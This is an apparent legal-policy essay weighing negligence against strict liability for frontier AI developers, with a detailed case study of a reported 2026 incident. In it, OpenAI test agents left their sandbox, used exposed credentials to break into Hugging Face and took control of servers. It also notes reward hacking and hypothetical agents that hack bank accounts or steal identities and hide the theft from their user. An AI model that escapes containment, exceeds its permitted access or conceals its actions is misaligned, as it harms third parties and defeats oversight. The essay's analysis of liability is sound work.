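# Courts' ability to define reasonable care for frontier AI, and the case for strict liability

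## Negligence, strict liability and the developers of frontier AI

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue whoever harmed them and recover money. In the United States, judges have built most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. Under the rule of negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonably careful person or firm would have taken in the same situation, given what was knowable then. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careful.

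Negligence law applies by default to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some legal scholars and campaigners want strict liability instead, and one of their main reasons is that judges and juries cannot reliably tell careful AI development from careless development. That claim is hard to assess without knowing what a court does in an ordinary negligence case.

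### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim requires all four of its elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a driver who knocked down a cyclist while reading a text message owed a duty of care to other road users, breached it by looking away, caused the collision, and left the cyclist with a broken leg and a hospital bill.

The judge decides whether a duty exists, and for bodily injury and property damage it nearly always does. Everyone owes a general duty of care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), and this duty does not require a contract. The duty is narrower for other losses, such as emotional distress or harm to reputation.

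The jury decides breach, meaning whether the defendant fell short of reasonable care. The judge may decide it instead only when the evidence would let reasonable jurors reach just one answer. Jurors can consider what other firms in the trade do, but industry practice alone does not settle the question. If a defendant violated a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Courts typically regard compliance with the rules as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care. When the work lies outside everyday experience, the plaintiff usually has to call an expert witness to explain what careful practitioners do, and the defendant calls its own. The judge decides beforehand whether each expert's method is sound enough for the jury to hear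 the testimony.

The jury normally decides causation too. The plaintiff has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was of a foreseeable kind. With AI, this can be the hardest element to prove. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Finally, the jury decides the amount of damages.

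The plaintiff must prove that each of the four elements is more likely than not. A jury that finds the evidence on breach evenly balanced, or cannot work out whether the developer was careful, must therefore decide for the defendant.

### The Hand formula and what it leaves over

The best-known attempt to say precisely what reasonable care requires comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew shifted some mooring lines in New York harbor, and the barge *Anna C* broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. Hand reasoned that the answer turned on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the loss if it did (L), and the burden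 of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking if

B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

The same arithmetic works for a developer, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company spends a year testing a model that is good at hacking. Without live monitoring, there is a 5% chance that the model gets out and does $100 million of damage, an expected loss of $5 million. Monitoring costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 1%. Because monitoring reduces the risk without removing it, its cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents, which is 4% of $100 million, or $4 million. Monitoring costs less than that, so a company that skips it is careless. Also running every test on machines with no network connection would remove the last 1% but cost another $3 million in lost time. This would prevent only $1 million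 of expected loss, so a reasonable company may decline to do it.

The 1% chance of a $100 million disaster that is left is the residual risk, meaning the risk of harm that remains after reasonable care. If the disaster happens, the victims bear the whole $100 million under negligence, because the company did everything the standard required. Under strict liability, the company pays. If the company skips the monitoring and this causes the accident, it pays under either rule. Because the rules differ when harm occurs despite reasonable care, the choice between them is largely about who bears residual risk.

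Judges seldom read the Hand formula to juries, and usually tell them only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Nobody has trustworthy values for the probability of harm (P) or the size of the loss (L) for a frontier model, which is partly why some argue that courts are not equipped to define reasonable care for frontier AI.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

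American courts have always limited strict liability to certain kinds of risk. The branch that matters most for AI covers abnormally dangerous activities, which older cases call ultrahazardous. Blasting is the standard example, and Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, uses it to argue for extending the rule to AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). Porcaro writes that tunnels and mines need dynamite, and that some debris will land in unexpected places however careful the crew is. Someone whose roof is hit does not have to show that the crew made a mistake.

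To decide which activities qualify, courts turn to the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. No legislature enacts them, but courts often adopt them. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second)*, from 1977, has six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
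- a likelihood that the harm, if it comes, will be great;
- an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- its inappropriateness to the place where the defendant carries it on;
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A court weighs the six factors together. An activity need not meet all of them, but meeting only one is normally not enough. The judge rather than the jury weighs the factors, which matters to anyone worried about juries.

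The *Restatement (Third)*, whose volume on physical harm came out in 2010, reduces the test to two conditions in section 20. First, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Second, it must not be one of common usage. Location and social value are no longer factors. Careful drivers kill people every year, but driving fails the second condition because almost everybody does it.

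Both versions tie the rule to physical harm to people or property. A data theft or a drained bank account does not obviously fit, and Porcaro concedes that the doctrine would have to expand to cover such harms.

### What a developer does that could be careful or careless

Very little of this law developed around anything like an AI laboratory. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, follows a model through baseline training, capability enhancement, release and internal use. At each stage, the developer makes choices about precautions that a jury could later examine.

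A company picks the training data and decides which behavior to reward, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. It also decides which dangerous abilities to test for and how tightly to contain the model during testing. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse certain requests and running classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The company also needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any safeguards. The developer can release the model in stages, first to a few trusted users and then to the public, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook. A company's staff may run a model for months before outsiders see it, often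 with fewer restrictions.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three imaginary cases that might lead to claims. In one, a company releases a model without seriously checking how criminals could misuse it, and a criminal builds a computer worm with its help. In another, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. They think existing negligence law would plausibly make the developer liable in all three.

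### Which rule applies today

Ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies today to a developer whose model causes harm that nobody at the company intended. Each alternative would require a court to take a step that courts have not settled on.

Van der Merwe and colleagues consider strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities conceivable, since only a handful of firms build frontier models and the risks may turn out to be unusually large. But courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. They also typically refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. That is an obstacle to suits over released models, but hardly to suits over a model that escapes from the developer's own tests.

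Products liability, the law on defective goods, combines strict rules with others that closely resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in its conversations. The ruling helps plaintiffs, but it came at an early stage of one case. Ramakrishnan counts internal use among the gaps in products liability, because a model still being tested internally has not gone to any customer. Plaintiffs would also have difficulty relying on the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, because a court would first have to treat a model as something like an employee.

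Ramakrishnan argues, with reservations, that negligence is the right main rule for this field and not just the existing one. Much of the earlier scholarship on AI liability took the opposite view. Court decisions don't yet offer much support for either side, because the first sizable group of suits over general-purpose models reached the courts only recently and the great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. A state legislature could also change the rule by statute at any time.

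### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Something close to the escaped-worm scenario happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents (copies of the models, each working on a task) looked for the answers outside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got onto the internet, found login credentials that users of Hugging Face had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face itself, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

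Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to add that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days.

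OpenAI did have safeguards. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. They could install software only through a server inside OpenAI's research network, and a security tool monitored that network for suspicious activity. But OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products and was using versions of the models that refused less. The test also lacked the automatic review and standing instructions that accompany its released models. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI wrote that the instructions and software setup of its public product can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, and that the automatic review would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

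The dates matter for any finding of breach, and these come from OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the software server as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
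| July 4–5 | Agent activity knocks out the software server. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control and shut the server down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker. |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the test. |
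| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

On July 17, three days before it made the connection, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the hack had affected its data.

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported in late July, before OpenAI published its account, that the company noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. The story cited unnamed people close to the investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said it contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. The August report supports the main point, since it puts the discovery a week after the intrusion ended. A later Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), described OpenAI agents hijacking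 two Hugging Face accounts and probing the site as early as May 13, although neither OpenAI nor the researchers found any link to the July breach.

A plaintiff would focus on June 27. By then OpenAI had an alarm and an explanation for it, some of its staff had seen agents on the internet a month before, and pausing a test would have been a small burden. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Its defense would be that the agents used previously unknown security flaws, and that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the message board meant. Both sides would have a real case, but juries regularly decide who knew what at hospitals and factories, and whether they should have stopped. Negligence in training looks harder for a jury to judge. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke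 out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators found the models had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting their environment. Whether a careful developer would have caught that in time is a question for specialists.

Porcaro calls the incident a perfect example of why advanced AI should carry strict liability, but it seems a better example of negligence. The article's complaint is that OpenAI tested an advanced model "with few safeguards" and took nearly a week to notice the result. That is an accusation of carelessness, which negligence already covers. Strict liability would have made a difference if OpenAI had kept the monitors on and stopped the run in June, and some agents had got out anyway.

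A claim by Hugging Face would probably be weakest on the kind of loss. Nobody was hurt and, as far as is known, no equipment broke. The company lost control of credentials and code and had to rebuild systems, and courts are much less willing to find a duty of care to prevent purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, and breaking into another company's servers is an obvious candidate. Alabama's attorney general, who sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, is investigating on the state's behalf and does not need to establish that wider duty first.

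## The argument from courts' limits, premise by premise

A jury would probably find OpenAI's training methods harder to judge than its failure to stop the hacking test in June 2026. Some people doubt that courts can judge such things at all, and they treat the doubt as a reason for strict liability. Their argument has five premises:

1. Under negligence, whether a developer pays depends on a court finding what reasonable care required.
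2. For frontier AI, courts cannot make that finding reliably.
3. Their mistakes distort the precautions that developers take, or leave victims unpaid.
4. Strict liability removes the finding and charges the developer for residual risk.
5. The developer is in the best position to weigh the risk against the cost of precautions.

If all five hold, the supporters conclude, developers should be strictly liable.

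Premises 1 and 4 describe how the two legal rules work, and both are roughly true by definition. Premises 2, 3 and 5 are empirical claims about how well judges and juries assess AI development, what happens to companies and victims when those assessments are wrong, and who knows most about the risks. Researchers could test them, for instance by giving the same evidence to mock jurors and to a panel of engineers.

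The argument also works only if the mistakes that strict liability prevents do more harm than the ones it makes worse, a comparison its supporters rarely spell out. Under either rule, a court has to decide whether the model caused the harm. If a jury wrongly blames a careful company for an accident, the company can still defend itself under negligence by showing that it took reasonable care, but it loses that defense under strict liability.

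The earlier company carelessly skipped $2 million of monitoring that would have cut the chance of a $100 million disaster from 5% to 1%. Suppose the disaster happens and the company's expert persuades the jury that monitoring would have cut the chance only to 4%. The benefit of monitoring then appears to be $1 million, less than its cost, so the jury finds that the company acted reasonably and the victims get nothing. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't have to decide how much monitoring would have helped. The company pays the $100 million either way, and because it knows this in advance, it has to weigh the cost of monitoring against the risk itself, using its own engineers and test results.

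Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, pointed out that a firm under negligence may skip a precaution if the need for it would be hard to prove in court. This supports premise 3 even if jurors are never confused, because the firm only has to expect that the plaintiff's proof will fail. Economists often leave this problem out by assuming that courts can easily tell whether a defendant was careful, as Shavell (1980) did in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a standard economic comparison of the two rules.

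### The exploding bottle

The argument is much older than AI. Part of it appears in the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving Coca-Cola bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one broke in her hand, severing nerves and muscles. Another employee threw away the pieces. Escola admitted that she could not show any specific negligent act and relied on res ipsa loquitur. This rule lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence.

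The majority upheld the verdict for Escola. An engineer from the glass manufacturer had testified that the company tested about one bottle in every 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, when the normal pressure was under 50, and that the tests were "pretty near" infallible. The bottler refilled used bottles without repeating these tests. It presented evidence about how carefully it checked the pressure and the glass, but the court held that the jury should weigh that evidence.

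Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop negligence from such cases, for several separate reasons. A manufacturer is "best situated" to protect people because it can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, which the public cannot do. An injured customer seldom knows enough about the manufacturing process to identify the cause of a defect or rebut the company's evidence. And if juries could infer negligence however strong the evidence of care, they were already imposing strict liability while calling it negligence, which Traynor called "needlessly circuitous."

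Strict liability for defective products eventually spread across the country, and Chamallas and Finley (2020) note that accounts of its origin often start with this opinion. But the opinion supports premise 5 of the argument about AI much better than premise 2. Traynor thought that customers could not investigate a bottling plant, but he did not claim that jurors could not understand one. In the same case, the majority relied on an engineer who had explained the testing to the jurors.

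### Calabresi and Hirschoff's test

By 1972, courts had a few years' experience with strict liability for products. Calabresi and Hirschoff observed that year, in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, that courts kept getting stuck on what counted as a defect. Some ended up balancing the cost of the accident against the cost of avoiding it, which is the negligence calculation that strict liability was meant to replace. This is a serious concern for anyone who accepts premise 4, because judges can remove the question of reasonable care from the rule and then reintroduce it when they define a defect.

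Calabresi and Hirschoff started from the Hand formula. If a court applied it perfectly, and everyone could foresee what the court would do, it would prevent every accident worth preventing. So would the reverse rule, under which the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than it cost. Under those conditions, the two rules differ only in who bears the cost of accidents that are not worth preventing. The choice therefore depends on which rule works better with real courts and real information. They cite a 1940 opinion in which Hand himself warned that the quantities in his test could hardly be estimated in practice.

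They proposed that courts stop doing the cost-benefit analysis and instead decide which party was in the best position to compare the costs of the accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That party, which economists call the cheapest cost avoider, would bear the loss whatever it had actually decided. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) mention another advantage of this approach, that the party with the highest costs of care does not waste money on precautions.

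The Hugging Face breach is an easy case for this test. OpenAI chose the models, switched off the classifiers and ran the evaluation, which Hugging Face did not know about. A court would not need to work out how much monitoring was enough. A harder case would be a hospital that connects a model to its own patient records, because the hospital may understand the danger of that connection better than the developer does. Calabresi and Hirschoff also recognized that the party best able to weigh the costs is not always the one best able to act, and in that case a court has to compare the parties' advantages. So premise 5 may be true of developers in most cases, but their test requires a court to check it rather than assume it.

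The case for the test was theoretical. According to Hackney's *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (2014), Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that negligence had so many faults that some alternative had to be better, but admitted he lacked the evidence to say which.

The economist Mario Rizzo was more sceptical still. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his argument, technology changes too fast for anyone to have the information judges would need to fine-tune the standard of care. He preferred strict liability because it spares judges elusive questions, including who the cheaper cost avoider is. But if courts know that little, they also cannot confirm that an AI developer is the cheaper cost avoider, and the case for holding it liable has to rest on the fact that its model caused the harm.

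### Who makes the argument now

Porcaro makes the argument about AI most directly, writing that negligence might force judges and juries to "decipher cutting-edge research" to work out what reasonable care or responsible product design looks like, while strict liability "dispenses with all of that." Porcaro gives this point one sentence in a short article and offers no evidence about actual judges or juries. The article relies more on residual risk, arguing that guardrails for a fast-changing and unpredictable technology are bound to be imperfect. The proposal also departs from premise 5. It might make the company that hosts a model, which need not be the developer, jointly liable with the person who uses it, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either.

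Law professor Gabriel Weil has a different main objection. He expects courts to check whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built or released the model. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the developer to the driver of an SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Under that approach, a company that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability if someone tricked its model into running a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

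On Weil's view, a court can decide the breach question correctly and still leave victims uncompensated, because the question is too narrow. Better-informed jurors would not fix this. Weil's objection is therefore stronger than Porcaro's in one respect, because evidence that juries handle technical testimony well would not weaken it. But it depends on a prediction about what courts will treat as part of the breach question, which Weil supports mostly with an analogy to driving.

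Weil also accepts premise 2, writing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that strict liability is "actually easier to implement than negligence" because courts need not settle what care requires in a highly technical field. But Weil wants juries to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that a model could have caused a catastrophe. To set the amount, jurors would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened. Weil admits that this is the harder task and replies that jurors can rely on the parties' experts, as they routinely do. If so, they could presumably rely on experts about monitoring and test design too, which makes it hard to maintain that they cannot judge whether a sandbox was secure.

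Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that negligence fits AI badly at an earlier point in the case, on duty and foreseeability. Henson calls the zone of foreseeable danger "murky," which makes it hard to say what duty a defendant owed, and says AI is so unpredictable that particular harms are almost impossible to foresee. But strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also involves foreseeability under the *Restatement (Third)* test, so a court that cannot tell what dangers a model posed will struggle with that test as well.

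Henson's main example, software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, is not a frontier model either. A 2019 study found that the software passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose. It predicted what patients would cost, and less had historically been spent on Black patients. Henson argues, plausibly, that doctors could not have detected this. But a jury judging the designers would have faced a fairly simple question, because the researchers traced the bias to one easily understood choice, the decision to predict cost. Henson claims only that some uses of AI qualify for strict liability.

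The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill in July 2026 that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that requiring victims to prove negligence sets them an impossible burden, because the important decisions about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few companies. The Institute also says that the most powerful AI companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. That claim is compatible with premise 5, since a company can know more than anybody else about a risk and still have too little reason to act on it. But the Institute is accusing these companies of carelessness, and a court that could see the evidence could already hold them liable for that under negligence.

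### Fairness, spreading losses and secrecy

These writers usually give several reasons for strict liability, and some have nothing to do with what courts can find out. A simple way to identify those is to imagine a court that always judges care correctly and see which reasons still hold.

Such a court would not affect the argument from fairness. The *Restatement (Second)*, in a comment that Henson quotes, says that anyone who creates an abnormal risk to their neighbors for their own purposes must compensate for the harm. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes a similar objection to the Hand formula, which lets people impose reasonable risks on others without paying for them, however accurately it is calculated.

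Loss spreading, the idea that many people should each bear a little of an accident's cost so that it does not ruin one victim, also remains a reason for strict liability. According to Hackney, it was the main policy behind strict liability for products. Traynor used it in *Escola*, reasoning that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public in its prices. The argument is strong for a victim like the waitress in *Escola*, whose hand was injured, and weaker for an insured company. It also does not show that the developer in particular should pay, since a public compensation fund could spread losses just as widely.

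Secrecy is closer to the argument from courts' limits, and people easily confuse the two. Secrecy keeps evidence from reaching the court, whereas the argument from courts' limits concerns what the court can do with the evidence it has. Lawmakers could address secrecy while keeping the negligence rule, either by requiring companies to report incidents and keep records or by making a developer prove that it was careful. None of this would help Porcaro's jurors understand the research, and opening every file at an AI company would give them more of it to decipher.

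### The same doubt, the opposite conclusion

Doubts about judges do not have to lead to strict liability. Kevin Frazier, an AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas, shares them but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). He worries that judges without deep technical expertise could make pivotal decisions that steer AI development in unintended ways. Because norms around AI are still forming and the technology is poorly understood, he thinks it would be premature to make tort law the main way of regulating it. He thinks state governments are no better equipped and that dozens of different state laws would burden small companies most. He wants Congress to set uniform rules.

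The two sides disagree because supporters of strict liability worry that a court will get reasonable care wrong in a particular case, while Frazier worries about courts making policy for a whole industry. Strict liability does not remove Frazier's worry, because declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous is about as pivotal a decision as a judge can make in this field. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, the judge also has to consider whether the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community.

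Weil (2025) answered Frazier a week later in *The Case for AI Liability*. Weil's central claim is that disagreement about risk favors liability. A regulator who writes safety rules in advance needs some agreement about how likely disasters are and how much to spend on preventing them, and there is none on AI. Liability operates after the fact, so nobody has to settle the disagreement first. Companies will pay a lot if the pessimists are right and little if the optimists are right. Weil also thinks that limited expertise in government strengthens the case for liability, because liability makes the companies, which know the most, responsible for finding precautions.

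This is a good answer, but only for strict liability. Under negligence the disagreement still matters, because jurors need some view of the probability and size of the harm to decide which precautions were worth taking. Weil largely grants this and says that he and Frazier partly agree about the limits of negligence. Weil's argument also requires at least some harms to be small enough for companies to pay for. If the pessimists are proved right by a single enormous disaster, liability for it will come too late to have influenced anyone's decisions, which is why punitive damages matter so much to the proposal.

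They also differed over a bill in Rhode Island that Weil helped design. Frazier objected that it could make developers liable even if they had taken considerable care. Weil defended it with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides the theft from the user. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that some specific precaution by the developer would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Judges and juries have much practice deciding whether a person's conduct was fraudulent. They would still have to decide what the user could have foreseen, but they would not have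 to evaluate the developer's training methods.

Frazier and Weil are closer on who should make the rule than their exchange suggests. Frazier wants Congress to make it. Weil thinks confidence in Congress is misplaced, given its record on technology, but would accept federal liability rules or more state laws like Rhode Island's. Weil had already written in 2024 that supporting liability did not mean leaving the law to judges.

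## Reasonable care when safety standards are not settled

Frazier's worry that AI norms are still forming is a common reason for doubting premise 2. A jury can judge a surgeon by what other surgeons do. For a frontier developer, it would find plenty of documents about AI safety, but nearly all date from 2023 or later, and very few specify a precaution developers should take.

### What the documents ask for

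The main American statute is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models, responds to serious incidents and manages the dangers of using its models internally. The company decides how much to promise under each heading. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Oddly, a company that falls slightly short of a demanding promise breaks the law, while one that keeps a weak promise complies.

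New York's RAISE Act ended up much the same. The legislature's 2025 version would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule close to a statutory negligence standard, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Both laws require companies to report critical safety incidents. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), that duty covers only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal obligation to disclose the Hugging Face breach. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, says the legislature's version would have required disclosure.

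The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to prescribing precautions. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories still write their own frameworks, but they must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases and lists security measures for model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

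Two general standards apply to almost any organization that uses AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, covers similar ground, and auditors can certify that an organization meets it. A company could satisfy both and still run hacking tests on a network with a path to the internet. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls for NIST to add guidance against "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts, a practice researchers found in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group, publishes papers on good practice in testing and safeguards, but they don't bind its members.

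That leaves the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, commit the company to testing for them, and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches some threshold. They differ on which abilities count and where the thresholds lie. OpenAI took persuasion off its list of tracked risks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The frameworks also keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was preparing to rewrite its framework.

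### What courts do with standards

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, studied how American courts treat such documents. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for reported decisions with phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability," read the results by hand, and kept 107 cases with relevant discussion of standards. The cases involve ladders, forklifts, power lines, bicycle helmets and cars, among other things. Complying with a standard was almost never conclusive, and failing to comply was rarely enough to make a defendant liable. A federal court in Georgia, for instance, let jurors consider ISO standards as evidence of due care but would not tell them that violating a standard was automatically a breach.

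The survey is modest evidence. Hurwitz and Lu call the sample too small for statistical analysis and don't count how many cases went each way. They gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, had it look for further patterns and draft the two main parts, and then revised the draft. At least one footnote seems to combine two surveyed cases into one that does not exist. But the main finding agrees with the Restatements and with what van der Merwe and colleagues had already said about regulation, so it would be surprising if a bigger sample reversed it.

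The exceptions mostly come from legislatures. A Michigan statute that the state's supreme court considered in 2003 made approval by the Food and Drug Administration a nearly complete defense for a drug maker. Texas presumes that a car maker is not liable if it met the federal safety standards, but a plaintiff can rebut this by proving that a standard was inadequate. SB 53 includes no such defense or presumption for frontier developers.

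Complying with safety standards helps a defendant most on punitive damages. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts generally refuse to award them against a company that met the standards, because compliance suggests that the company did not consciously disregard a danger. This is a problem for Weil's proposal, which depends on punitive damages for near-catastrophes. A developer that followed a weak standard could be found to have breached its duty of care and still have a good argument against punitive damages.

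### The tugs without radios

The leading case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have let its crew hear the storm forecast in time to take shelter. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion 15 years later, held the tugs' owner responsible. Receivers were cheap compared with a barge full of coal. Hand reasoned that custom was good evidence of what care required, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts had to make the final decision.

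In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge thought that radios were almost universal on coastwise tugs. Judge Learned Hand thought there was no custom, because some tugs had receivers and some did not. He still ruled against the owner, writing that when some people had thought a device necessary, a court could say that "they were right, and the others too slack." People usually cite the case for the broader idea that a judge can condemn the habits of an entire industry.

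This fits frontier AI much better than an industry with one settled practice does. Developers disagree about which precautions are worth taking, and a court may side with the more careful ones. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary documents such as NIST's already have some legal force, because American courts ask what practice is reasonable and not just what is common. That seems right, but their force is weak when they don't mention the precaution at issue. A plaintiff using the AI Risk Management Framework can mostly point to a process, whereas Hand could point to a specific device that a tug owner could buy.

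### Broken statutes and broken promises

A plaintiff's easiest route is negligence per se, the rule that violating a safety statute can establish breach without debate about what was reasonable. The statute must have been aimed at the kind of harm that happened. The standard example is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a New York case about a law requiring lights on vehicles at night. The rule works best when the statute requires something concrete. Courts tend to treat vaguer mandates, such as the federal requirement that employers provide a safe workplace, as evidence of negligence at most.

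SB 53 fits this rule badly. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at the same 50 casualties or $1 billion, so the theft of Hugging Face's code is hardly the kind of harm the legislature had in mind. A developer that failed to publish a framework would resemble the defendant in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), who treated a patient while unlicensed. New York's highest court held that his lack of a license did not prove that he treated the patient negligently, because the plaintiff still had to show a logical connection between breaking the licensing law and the careless act.

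A developer that broke a promise in its published framework would be more exposed to liability. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a Michigan case about an electric utility, a federal court treated the industry's electrical code and the company's internal standards only as evidence of negligence. But the utility's violation of a condition in its Army Corps of Engineers permit contributed to a finding of negligence per se. SB 53 makes a company's internal standard more like the permit, because the law now requires the company to follow it. This gives a court at least a plausible reason to give the promise extra weight, although the harm would still have to be the kind the law was meant to prevent.

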